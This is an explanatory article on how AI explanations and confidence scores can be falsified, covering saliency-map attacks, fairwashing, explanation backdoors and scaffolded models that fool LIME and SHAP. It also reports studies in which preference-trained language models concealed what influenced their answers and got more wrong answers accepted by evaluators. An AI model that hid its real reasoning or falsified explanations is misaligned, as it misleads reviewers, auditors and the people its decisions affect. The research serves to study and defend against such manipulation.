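# Manipulated AI explanations and confidence displays, and the misplaced trust they cause

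## What do explanations and confidence scores tell a human reviewer, and who could falsify them?

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why a model produced a particular output. A confidence score is an estimate of how likely that output is to be right. Banks, hospitals and courts that use machine-learning models may show one or both to the person who has the final say on a case, to help them decide whether to rely on the output. In most such systems, the model reaches its decision without using the displayed explanation or score, so either can be changed without changing any decision. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) surveys more than 50 papers on ways to make such changes deliberately, defences against them, and the related manipulation of fairness measures.

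Suppose a bank uses a model to score each loan applicant's record between 0 and 1 for the outcome "refuse". One applicant scores 0.8. The loan officer's screen shows a recommendation to refuse, a confidence of 80%, and a short ranked list of reasons: missed payments (0.4) and a short time in the present job (0.1). The officer can override the model but has no access to it and only a few minutes to decide.

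The loan officer is a reviewer, a person who accepts or overrides a system's output on a single case. An auditor, such as a regulator, judges whether the model as a whole may be used. The model provider is the organisation that builds or runs the model, and it usually supplies the explanations too. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) made much the same distinction between trusting a prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. They proposed explanations to help with both.

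### How the explanation methods work

The ranking on the officer's screen is a feature attribution, which assigns each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. It is also a post-hoc explanation, because a separate procedure generates it after the model has produced that output.

For an image classifier the features are pixels, and the attribution takes the form of a heat map over the picture, known as a saliency map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, described the basic version. Write S(I) for the score a network gives to some class, say "dog", on an image I. The score is a complicated function of the pixels, but close to one particular image a linear function approximates it:

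S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the derivative of S with respect to I at that image.

The vector w has one entry for each pixel and colour channel. The method takes the absolute value of each entry, keeps the largest across the colour channels, and draws the result as brightness. The calculation takes a single backward pass through the network. A small change to a bright pixel would move the score a great deal. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes such a pixel as one the network is "looking at". This is a looser claim than the calculation supports, because the derivative measures sensitivity to tiny changes and the absolute value discards whether a pixel counted for or against the class. The textbook also describes Grad-CAM, a common variant that weights the feature maps of a late layer by their average gradients and keeps only the positive contributions, which gives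 a coarser but less noisy map.

LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. It makes many altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies that lie closest to the original. Ribeiro and colleagues write the explanation of an input x as

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

Here f is the model, G is the set of simple models under consideration, πₓ is a weight that falls off with distance from x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as a cap on the number of features. The term L is a weighted squared error over the altered copies,

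L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where z is an altered copy and z′ is its simplified description, for instance a list of which words are present. The weights of the winning g become the ranking. For text LIME deletes words, and for images it greys out patches. For a table of numbers such as a loan record, one common implementation adds random noise to each entry.

LIME can expose real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from message headers and had nothing to do with either subject. A reviewer who saw only the accuracy figure would have had reason to trust the model.

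Many of the altered copies, however, are unlike any input the model receives in use. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) plotted the records of 6,172 defendants from Florida together with LIME-style copies of them, and the copies were distributed very differently from the real records. Because such copies are off-distribution, someone can build a scaffolded model, which decides real cases one way and responds to an explanation tool's synthetic probes another way.

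SHAP starts from a question in game theory: how should players who earned a sum together divide it? The players are the features and the sum is the model's output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, measure the change in the model's expected output as each feature becomes known, and average that change over every order in which the features could arrive. Write v(S) for the expected output when only the features in S are known. With n features, the attribution to feature i is

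φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

summed over every set S that leaves i out. With two features only two orders exist, each with weight one half, and the formula shrinks to

φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(1 and 2) − v(2)],

and likewise for φ₂ with the features exchanged.

In the loan example, the model's expected output is 0.3, the average refusal score, when neither feature is known. It is 0.7 when only the missed payments are known, 0.4 when only the short employment is known, and 0.8 when both are known. SHAP therefore assigns missed payments ½(0.7 − 0.3) + ½(0.8 − 0.4) = 0.4 and short employment ½(0.4 − 0.3) + ½(0.8 − 0.7) = 0.1. The two values sum to 0.5, the difference between 0.3 and 0.8. The order of the features makes no difference here, since missed payments add 0.4 whether they come first or last. If the score with both features had been 0.9, missed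 payments would have added 0.4 coming first and 0.5 coming last, and SHAP would have reported the average, 0.45.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only additive attribution with three properties: the numbers sum to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature never loses credit when its contribution grows. The proof covers how the sum is divided but takes the values v(S) as given. Most models cannot accept a record with blanks, so in practice SHAP fills the unknown features from background records, and some of the resulting combinations may not describe any real applicant. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, is LIME's regression with different weights.

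### What the confidence figure means

A confidence display is any figure or wording shown to a person as the system's certainty about an output. In a neural network that sorts inputs into classes, the figure usually comes from the softmax function. The network produces a raw score zᵢ for each class i, known as a logit, and softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

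The largest of these is the confidence. For the loan, "refuse" gets 0.8 and "approve" 0.2, and the screen shows 80%.

Nothing in the formula makes 80% mean that the model is right eight times in ten. Agreement between confidence and accuracy is a separate property, calibration. In the definition of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a model has perfect calibration if, for every value p, its answers at confidence p are right with probability p. Of 100 predictions at 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error. It groups n predictions into M bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the predictions:

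ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

If a model makes 60 of 100 loan decisions at 90% confidence and gets 48 of them right, that bin has an accuracy of 80%, a gap of 0.1 between confidence and accuracy. If it makes the other 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right, their gap is zero. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. Averaging can also hide differences between applicants within a bin. A bin at 80% confidence has no gap if decisions are always right for half the applicants and right 60% of the time for the other half.

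In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that large networks of the day were on average markedly more confident than they were accurate, while an older and much smaller network was close to calibrated. Part of their remedy was temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number. This changes the confidence but not the order of the classes, so classification accuracy stays the same, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. In the loan example, the odds for refusal are 4 to 1, or 80%. Halving the logits makes the odds 2 to 1, and the screen shows 67%. Doubling them makes the odds 16 to 1, and the screen shows 94%. The bank refuses the applicant in every case. An honest engineer uses held-out data to choose the number, but deliberate attacks on calibration also exploit the freedom to change the confidence without changing the decision.

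Some systems also use the confidence score to abstain, which means leaving a case undecided when the score falls below a threshold. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic network that passes a patient to a human doctor when its confidence is low. Whoever controls the score in such a system also controls which cases a person sees.

### Fidelity, faithfulness and plausibility

People can mean different things by a "good" explanation, and an explanation can be good in one sense but worthless in another.

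Fidelity is the share of cases on which a surrogate model, a simple and readable model built to imitate a complex one, gives the same decision as the original. If a two-line rule about missed payments agrees with the bank's model on 95 of 100 applications, its fidelity is 95%. The same measure can be used to compare an altered model with the original.

An explanation is faithful if it names what actually produced the output. The bank's model might ignore missed payments and use postcodes instead, in a region where the two are correlated. The rule would still score 95%, but it would be unfaithful.

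*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines the plausibility of an explanation as how convincing it is to people, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation was faithful. The paper treats pursuing plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people cannot tell by looking at an explanation whether it is faithful to the model's reasoning, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. People rate plausibility instead. Even if people make better decisions with the explanations than without them, that does not show that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier whose heat maps highlight random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks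 when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would do better at their task, although none of the maps reflected the model's reasoning. They also consider a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge's reliance on it has legal consequences.

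But they also caution that any explanation short of the whole model is an approximation and loses something, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They would therefore grade faithfulness by degree. This complicates the search for manipulation, because one unfaithful explanation is weak evidence of bad intent.

### Errors with no attacker

Ordinary explanation methods can go wrong even when nobody manipulates them. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) gave an early demonstration. The team took a network that reads handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, and made a twin for the same digits with values from −1 to 0. They adjusted the first layer to cancel the shift, so the two networks had the same weights and gave the same outputs. Plain gradient maps were identical for both networks. Maps that multiply the gradient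 by the pixel value differed, because a black pixel counts as 0 in one encoding and −1 in the other, so it drops out of one map and can appear in the other. Several more elaborate methods gave matching maps only with certain reference images. The team then designed shifts that made a drawing of their choice appear in the map, which is a short step towards an attack.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, tested five methods, including LIME and SHAP, in cases where the right answer was known. They scrambled the labels on photographs of birds so that nothing in the pictures predicted them, then added an artefact such as a watermark or a blur to the images of one class, so a network could score well only by using the artefact. Of 100 networks, 70 passed 95% accuracy, and for those a correct attribution map should have put nearly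 all its weight on the altered region. No method did so consistently. SHAP came closest, putting 69% of its weight there on average when the region covered 40% of the image and a random map would have scored 40%. LIME also relies on random sampling, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies as a source of uncertainty in its explanations.

These results come from particular methods on small image tasks, so they do not show that every attribution misleads. They do make manipulation somewhat easier to deny, because a provider caught with a wrong explanation can plausibly blame the method.

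### Who could falsify the display, and to what end

An outsider can falsify an explanation by altering the input. In the notation of Baniecki and Biecek, where f is the model and g the explanation procedure, the attacker replaces an input x with a near-copy x′ such that f(x) ≈ f(x′) but g(f, x) and g(f, x′) differ. For example, the model still labels a photograph of a dog "dog", but the heat map no longer highlights the dog. An outsider who can reach the training data has more options, such as planting a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only when an input carries a chosen pattern.

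The model provider is better placed than any outsider to falsify explanations. It can retrain the model to change the explanations while barely changing the decisions. It can also leave the model alone and replace the explanation procedure, or try several procedures and show the most flattering result. Fairwashing means presenting an unfair model as fair by selecting or manipulating its explanations. Slack and colleagues explain the motive. A company wants to deploy a biased model for credit, bail or parole decisions, but customers and regulators may probe the model first and are unlikely to approve it if they find the bias.

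Other software often sits between the model and the screen. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) describes a financial assistant built on a large language model, in which a compromised program intercepts the explanation on its way to the user's browser and rewrites it. The attacker cannot change the model or the displayed answer. This is a threat model rather than a report of an incident, but it adds anyone who maintains a plug-in or a prompt template to the list of people who could falsify an explanation.

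The remaining source of false explanations is training that can produce them without anyone intending it. Developers commonly have people, or a reward model that imitates their ratings, score a language model's responses, and then train the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scorer sees only text, so, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out, it cannot tell genuine reasoning from a rationalisation composed afterwards. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave a small Llama model algebra problems along with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solutions. The model was right 18.1 percentage points more often with the solution present than without it, but the share of responses that acknowledged using it differed by only 1.6 points. Training on a reward model's preferences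 then widened such gaps in seven of eight comparisons, across this task and another on gender stereotypes, with no matching rise in acknowledgement. The reward model had given lower scores to responses that admitted using the book, since they also admitted breaking an instruction. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found a similar bias in GPT-4o acting as a reward model. In 63% to 71% of comparisons, depending on the model that wrote the responses, GPT-4o preferred the response that concealed what had influenced the answer.

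Such training can lead people to accept more wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators up to three minutes to judge a model's answer to a reading question along with its written argument. The researchers used an ordinary preference-training method and did not intend to make the model deceptive. Training barely improved the model's accuracy, but on questions it got wrong both before and after, the share of answers evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The models were small by present standards and the time limit was tight, so the effect may differ in size in other settings.

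Someone who intends to deceive usually wants either to hide a model's bias from an auditor or to get a wrong output past a reviewer. In the first case, the model's decisions may be exactly the ones the provider wants, and the deception succeeds if the protected attribute, such as race or sex, drops out of the explanations across many cases. A researcher can demonstrate this entirely by computer. In the second case, only an experiment with people can show whether the deception works, so Fan and colleagues compare the trust that participants report in wrong answers with persuasive explanations against their trust in answers with benign explanations.

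Both aims lead to misplaced trust, which is reliance on a model or an output that the person would reject if they knew how it was produced or that it was wrong. Trust can be misplaced even when the output is correct. If the model refused the loan applicant because of her sex, the officer who agreed with the refusal because of her missed payments was misled, even if she really was a poor risk.

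## How can a saliency map be changed while the model's answer stays the same?

An attacker can change a saliency map by altering either the image or the model. A classifier's answer depends on the value of a function at the image, while a gradient map shows the function's slope there. Two nearly identical images can have the same value but very different slopes, and so can two models given the same image.

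### Altering the image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, gave an early demonstration. For an image x with map I(x), they looked for a small disturbance δ that would

maximise D( I(x), I(x + δ) ), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value and the same predicted class,

where D measures how far the map has moved. Their procedure takes 300 small steps in whichever direction increases D, and keeps the most damaging image that the network still labels as before. Two versions of the attack had no particular new map in view. One lowered the weight on the pixels that had mattered most, and the other pushed the map's centre of mass as far as possible from where it started.

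The team ran both attacks on 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. As a baseline, they randomly shifted every pixel value up or down by ε. With ε = 8, on the usual 256-level scale, this noise alone left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels in the top 1,000. A difference between the maps of two near-identical images therefore doesn't prove an attack. But the noise mostly reshuffled pixels locally and kept the map's overall shape, while the attacks changed the maps far more, and the centre-of-mass version visibly moved the highlighted area. No predicted label changed, and the network's confidence hardly changed.

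A third version aimed to concentrate the map on a chosen region. In one photograph of a trailer truck, it moved the highlight from the truck to a cloud above it. Ghorbani and colleagues also attacked another kind of explanation, influence functions, which list the training examples that most affected an output. On 200 pictures of roses and sunflowers, a disturbance of the same size left, on average, only two of the original five most influential examples in the top five.

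Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and specified the whole map in advance. In their opening example the altered photograph produces a map that spells out "this explanation was manipulated". To find the altered image x′ they minimised

L = ‖h(x′) − hᵗ‖² + γ ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the explanation method, hᵗ the target map and g the network's output for all classes. The first term pulls the map towards the target. The second holds the whole set of outputs in place, including the confidence, and γ sets the balance between the two. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and gradient descent adjusts only the pixels.

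This runs into a difficulty with the networks in common use, whose units apply the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The slope of ReLU is 0 on one side of zero and 1 on the other, and it is constant on each side, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists. A gradient map is already a first derivative of the network. Gradient descent on the map needs a second one, finds zero, and gives no hint of which pixels to change. During the optimisation Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with a rounded version,

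softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz)),

which comes very close to ReLU when β is large but has a usable second derivative. They then tested the finished image on the original ReLU network, so the success of the attack does not depend on the substitution.

They tested six explanation methods on VGG-16, a standard image classifier, using 100 images for each method. The methods included plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it at each layer among the units that fed it. In each run, they used the map of one random ImageNet photograph as the target and altered a second photograph so that its map would match. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog to produce the map of a cat. VGG-16 gave every altered image the same classification as the original, and the median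 change in its output was on the order of 0.001. By three numerical measures of similarity, the new maps closely resembled their targets and the altered photographs closely resembled the originals. Results were comparable for three other network designs.

### Why a small step can redraw the map

The images that give the network exactly the same output as the original form a surface in the space of possible images, much as a contour line on a hiking map joins points of equal height. The gradient at any point is perpendicular to this surface. An attacker can therefore change the gradient without changing the output by moving along the surface to a nearby point where the surface faces a different direction. A tiny step is enough where the surface bends sharply, but no such point exists if the surface is flat.

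A circle shows the effect in two dimensions. On a circle of radius 1, a step of 0.1 along the edge turns the perpendicular by 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. On a circle of radius 0.1, the same step turns it by a full radian, about 57 degrees. Curvature is one over the radius, so the turn equals the curvature times the length of the step. Dombrowski and colleagues prove the general version for softplus networks, with the gradient map h scaled to length one:

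‖h(p) − h(p₀)‖ ≤ |λₘₐₓ| · d(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · d(p, p₀).

Here p and p₀ are two images on the surface, λₘₐₓ is the sharpest curvature in the neighbourhood, d is the length of the shortest route between the images along the surface, and C depends on the network's weights. The theorem assumes that the gradient never gets too close to zero. On a winding surface the route can be much longer than the straight-line distance, so two images that look alike can have very different maps and still satisfy the bound. The bound also gives no protection to a ReLU network, which corresponds to an infinite β, because its surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature has no limit.

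Ghorbani and colleagues give another reason why saliency maps for images are especially easy to manipulate. To a first approximation, a disturbance δ to the input changes the gradient by H·δ, where H is the matrix of the score's second derivatives. In a linear model H is zero, so the map doesn't change. With a single non-linear layer, the largest relative change in the map grows with the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are equal and the weight vector has length one, that sum is the square root of the number of inputs. Going from 100 inputs to 10,000 then makes the largest change ten times greater, even with the same limit on the change to each pixel. In this simple model the same disturbance would also shift the prediction. In deeper networks, the direction that most disturbs the map can be perpendicular to the one that most disturbs the prediction, which lets an attacker change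 the map without changing the prediction.

Whether the altered map is false depends on what a reader takes it to mean. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient method correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one, and that the sensitivity itself changes abruptly between them. But a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy, which is one of their examples, reads it as the reason for the diagnosis. Two scans that she cannot tell apart would then lead her to biopsy different places.

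### Smoothing the map, and attacking the smoothed map

Because the bound is proportional to β, a small β limits how much the map can change. Dombrowski and colleagues propose calculating the map on a copy of the network that replaces ReLU with softplus, with β around 1, while the original network still makes the decision. The curvature of softplus at zero is β/4, so reducing β from 100 to 1 cuts it from 25 to 0.25. When the team applied this β-smoothing to images they had already manipulated, it restored the original maps for every method they tried.

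An older technique, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image many times and averages the resulting maps. It had much the same effect as β-smoothing, which for a one-layer network is provably equivalent to averaging over noise of a particular shape. But β-smoothing needs only one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50.

An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map directly by including it in the loss. Dombrowski and colleagues tried this with 100 targeted attacks on gradient and LRP maps. The smoothed maps were less like the target than the unsmoothed ones, even though the changes to the images were as large or larger. Smoothing therefore makes the attack harder but does not rule it out. It also makes the map less faithful, because the map now describes a smoothed version of the network rather than the network that made the decision.

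Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, object that this kind of defence protects the wrong quantity. A bound on the total difference between two maps treats all pixels alike, but people look at the few brightest ones. In one of their image examples, the attacked map that lay closer to the original by total difference kept only 36% of the original's top 50 pixels, while a more distant one kept 92%. They therefore try to preserve the ranking. Let G be the gap in importance between a top feature i and a lesser feature j. On the way from the original input to any other within distance ε, the average gap is at least

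G − (ε/2) · ‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖,

where Hᵢ and Hⱼ describe how fast the two importances change with the input. Suppose the importances are 0.30 and 0.28, ε is 0.1 and the last factor is 1. The bound is 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03, which guarantees nothing. Halving the last factor by smoothing still leaves it at −0.005. Widening the gap to 0.10 raises it to 0.05. Their training method, R2ET, accordingly rewards wide gaps as well as low curvature, and in their experiments it preserved the top features better than earlier defences did, without loss of accuracy.

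R2ET's "provable" guarantee covers only the average gap along a path, which can be positive even if the ranking has flipped by the end of the path. A certificate that no input within ε can flip the ranking would be stronger. Because R2ET is a training method, it can help an honest provider defend against outsiders, but it cannot protect anyone from the provider.

### Altering the model

An altered image falsifies one map, whereas an altered model can falsify the maps of all the images it will ever process. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, took three trained ImageNet classifiers and continued their training with the loss

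classification loss + λ · (penalty on the map).

The penalty determines what the false map looks like. One version pulls every map towards a fixed pattern, such as the frame of the picture. Another suppresses the pixels that mattered most in the original model, and a third moves the map's centre of mass. The team then measured how often the new map met a threshold set for each aim, using 10,000 images not used in training. The success rate varied with the network and the aim, from 67% to 99.9% for Grad-CAM and from 27% to 99.9% for LRP, where eight of the nine results exceeded 50%.

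A harder version swapped the maps of two classes, so that on a picture containing both an elephant and a fire engine, the map for "elephant" highlighted the fire engine. The swap worked on about 95% of test pictures for one network with LRP, but almost never for the third network, DenseNet121. Across all versions, the manipulated models lost 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points of accuracy. An auditor who had only the manipulated model would have no reason to find its accuracy suspicious.

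Heo and colleagues tested whether the extra training had changed one manipulated model's reasoning, in which case its new maps would be accurate. They altered the pixels of 10,000 images in order of supposed importance and measured how much the predictions worsened. When the order came from the original maps, the predictions of the original and manipulated models worsened by almost the same amount. When it came from the false maps, both models' predictions worsened less than under a random order. The manipulated model evidently still relied on the same pixels as before, and its maps highlighted pixels that mattered less than average.

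Heo and colleagues also describe how a developer could benefit. They trained a classifier to predict income from census records, and its LRP explanation gave high importance to race and sex. After they manipulated the classifier, its accuracy was essentially the same, but race and sex no longer appeared in the explanation. SmoothGrad was again harder to fool. The team could produce a convincing false map with it only if they reduced one network's top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses, by about 10%.

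Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove that for any classifier and any target map, there is another classifier that agrees with the first on all real data but produces a map close to the target. Real photographs or loan records fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible inputs, because their features depend on one another. Training and testing fix the model's values on this sheet, and therefore its slopes along the sheet, but leave the slopes that point away from it undetermined. A gradient map includes both kinds of slope. If the sheet has d dimensions and the full space has D, the second classifier's map differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most d/D, once the maps have been suitably rescaled. With 1,000 dimensions out of 150,000, the error would be below 0.007. The theorem covers plain gradients,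 gradients multiplied by the input, and one form of LRP. It proves only that the second classifier exists, so to find one, Anders and colleagues use a two-term loss like that of Dombrowski and colleagues, but adjust the network's weights instead of the pixels.

Their loan example needs no neural network. A bank scores applicants by

0.9 · gender + 0.1 · income,

with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women, so the model discriminates heavily and its gradient, (0.9, 0.1), shows it. The bank now adds a third feature, taxes paid, which for every applicant is 0.4 times income. The quantity 0.4 · income − taxes is then always zero, and the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without affecting anyone:

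0.9 · gender + 400.1 · income − 1000 · taxes.

For a man with an income of 1 in the model's units, and therefore taxes of 0.4, gradient times input used to assign 0.9 to gender and 0.1 to income. It now assigns 0.9 to gender, 400.1 to income and −400 to taxes, so the bar for gender is barely visible on a bar chart. An alert auditor might notice that the two large numbers nearly cancel, but this would be much harder to spot with thousands of pixels instead of three features.

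To fix this, Anders and colleagues propose removing everything from the map that points away from the sheet. In the loan example, this leaves about 0.9 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes with either of the bank's two formulas, so the discrimination is visible again. However, the auditor has to know the shape of the sheet. A single equation describes it in the loan example, but for photographs someone would have to estimate it from data. The provider could exploit a related weakness in LIME and SHAP, because these explanation tools query the model directly on inputs that lie off the sheet.

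A provider or an intruder may prefer a model whose maps are honest most of the time. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, plant a backdoor that makes the maps false only when the input carries a trigger pattern. Their loss for each training example is

(1 − λ) · (classification loss) + λ · (difference between the model's map and rₓ),

where rₓ is the original model's map if the example is clean, and a map of the attacker's choice if it carries the trigger. One model can hold several triggers, each with its own target map. The simplest variant leaves the answer alone and changes only the map.

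Two other variants also change the answer. In a red-herring attack, the trigger produces a wrong answer and a map that draws attention elsewhere. In full disguise, it produces a wrong answer with the map that the original model would have given, so the map doesn't reveal the trigger. Noppel and colleagues report that full disguise can defeat tools that search for backdoors by inspecting explanations. Which variant is more useful depends on the task. In their test on an Android malware classifier, full disguise would have been pointless, because the explanation for a program labelled "harmless" would have listed its malicious features. They used a red-herring attack instead, and the explanation listed harmless features.

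Baniecki and Biecek describe a reverse arrangement by Viering and colleagues, in which the model gives false Grad-CAM maps by default and a secret pattern in the input restores the true ones. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) proposes countering explanation-aware backdoors with extensive use of batch normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales a layer's values using averages stored during training.

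### What an attacker needs

The attacks described so far require either the network's derivatives or control over its weights, which an outsider seldom has. The attack in *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) needs only the predictions and explanations that the system returns. Suppose the system labels a photograph "dog", with "cat" as its second choice. The attacker finds a picture that the system labels "cat" with high confidence, requests the explanation for it, and selects the pixels that counted most in favour of "cat". The attacker then blends those pixels into the dog photograph in a single step, without optimisation, using a weight α of between 3% and 15%.

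The method's low requirements are an advance, but how much more it changes the map than random noise does depends heavily on the network. Pesce and colleagues measured the total difference between the old and new maps as a percentage of the old map, using ImageNet pictures and three explanation methods. With α at 3% and the top tenth of the favourable pixels, the attack changed explanations from a SHAP variant for neural networks by 72% on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, while random noise changed them by 32%. The transformer's confidence moved by about one percentage point. On ResNet-18, an older design, the attack changed the explanations by 38% and noise by 35%, and with only the top hundredth of the pixels, noise changed them more than the attack did. The attacker also cannot choose what the new map shows.

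| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Ghorbani and colleagues | The network's derivatives and the chance to alter the input | One image at a time |
| Dombrowski and colleagues | The same, plus a target map | One image at a time |
| Pesce and colleagues | Predictions, explanations and a picture from the rival class | One image at a time |
| Heo and colleagues | Control over further training, and training images | All inputs |
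| Anders and colleagues | Control over training or over the choice of features | All inputs |
| Noppel and colleagues | Control over training, and a way to place the trigger | Inputs that carry the trigger |

The claim that the altered images escape notice rests on numerical similarity measures and the researchers' own inspection. Ghorbani, Dombrowski, Pesce and their respective colleagues did not show the images to independent viewers, and Pesce and colleagues concede that people differ in what they can see. Heo and colleagues judged their false maps by eye and by thresholds they set themselves, and Noppel and colleagues compare maps using pixel-level measures. A reviewer normally sees a map without the original, so a false map has to be believable by itself, and its distance from the original is a poor guide to that. A map that highlights the frame of every picture is a success by Heo and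 colleagues' measure but might well make a reviewer suspicious, while a list of harmless features beside the label "harmless" gives her much less reason to check further.

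## How can a discriminatory model pass a LIME or SHAP check?

LIME and SHAP test a model on synthetic records, so a scaffolded model can pass by giving harmless answers to those records while discriminating against real people. Slack and colleagues showed that a provider can build a scaffolded model with only its biased model and a sample of real records.

### Building a scaffolded model

The construction has four parts. The first is the biased model, f, which makes the decisions the provider wants. Slack and colleagues chose extreme cases in which f depended only on race or, in one dataset, only on gender.

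The innocuous model, ψ, depends on a feature unrelated to the protected attribute. For two datasets, the team added a made-up column uncorrelated with race, and ψ output that column's value. For the third, ψ used an existing column, the loan rate as a percentage of income.

The detector separates real records from synthetic ones. To train it, the team copied the real records and altered the copies as each tool does. For LIME, they added random noise to every entry, and for SHAP, they replaced a random subset of entries with background values. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell the copies from the originals.

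A simple rule joins the parts:

e(x) = f(x) if the detector classifies x as real, and ψ(x) otherwise.

In a toy example, r is 1 for applicants from one group and 0 for everyone else, and u is an irrelevant feature that is randomly 1 or 0. The biased model outputs r and the innocuous model outputs u. The records have other columns that affect neither output but help the detector spot copies. A simplified LIME probes all four combinations of r and u and weights them equally in its linear fit.

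| Synthetic record (r, u) | Output if the detector flags all four | Output if it takes (1,0) for a real case |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| **Fitted weight of r** | **0** | **0.5** |
| **Fitted weight of u** | **1** | **0.5** |

When points are evenly spread, as they are here, a feature's weight is the average output where the feature is 1 minus the average output where it is 0. In the last column, the average output is 1 where r is 1 and 0.5 where r is 0, so r gets a weight of 0.5, which reveals the bias. A mistake about (0,0) or (1,1) would not have changed the output, because f and ψ agree on those records.

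### What happened on real data

Slack and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. COMPAS contains records of the Florida defendants described earlier, and the task is to predict whether a defendant is at high risk of reoffending. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 American communities, with the white share of the population as the sensitive feature. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants, and its biased model used gender. The team built the scaffolded models on 90% of each dataset and tested them on the rest.

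| | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME ranks the irrelevant feature first | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP attack with one irrelevant feature succeeds | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| Fidelity of the model built to fool LIME | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fidelity of the model built to fool SHAP | 91% | 75% | 80% |

Race alone determined the model's decision about one COMPAS defendant, both before and after the attack. But the attack changed LIME's coefficient for race from −0.42 to 0.0, and its coefficient for a made-up feature from 0.0 to 0.42.

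The fidelity figures show that the model built to fool SHAP discriminated noticeably less consistently than the provider's original biased model. The two models can differ on a real record only when the detector mistakes it for a synthetic one. Even then, they agree half the time if the irrelevant feature is an even coin toss. On that assumption, a fidelity of 75% means that the detector mistook about half of the real communities for synthetic records.

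### Why SHAP resists more

One reason is that SHAP's attributions must add up to the difference between the output for the real record and the average output for the background, while LIME's regression has no such requirement. Suppose an applicant has r = 1, u = 0 and an income of 5, and SHAP compares her with a background record that has r = 0, u = 0 and an income of 2. The detector correctly flags every mixture of the two records, so the model outputs u, which is 0, for each mixture. It also outputs 0 for the background record.

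But the applicant's own record is real, so the model outputs 1 for it, and SHAP divides that 1 among the features. Since u is the same in both records, u gets 0. The output rises only when r and income both take the applicant's values, so each gets 0.5. The protected feature therefore ties for the largest attribution even though the detector classified every record correctly. For an applicant with r = 1 and u = 1, the two models give the same output, and SHAP attributes all of it to u.

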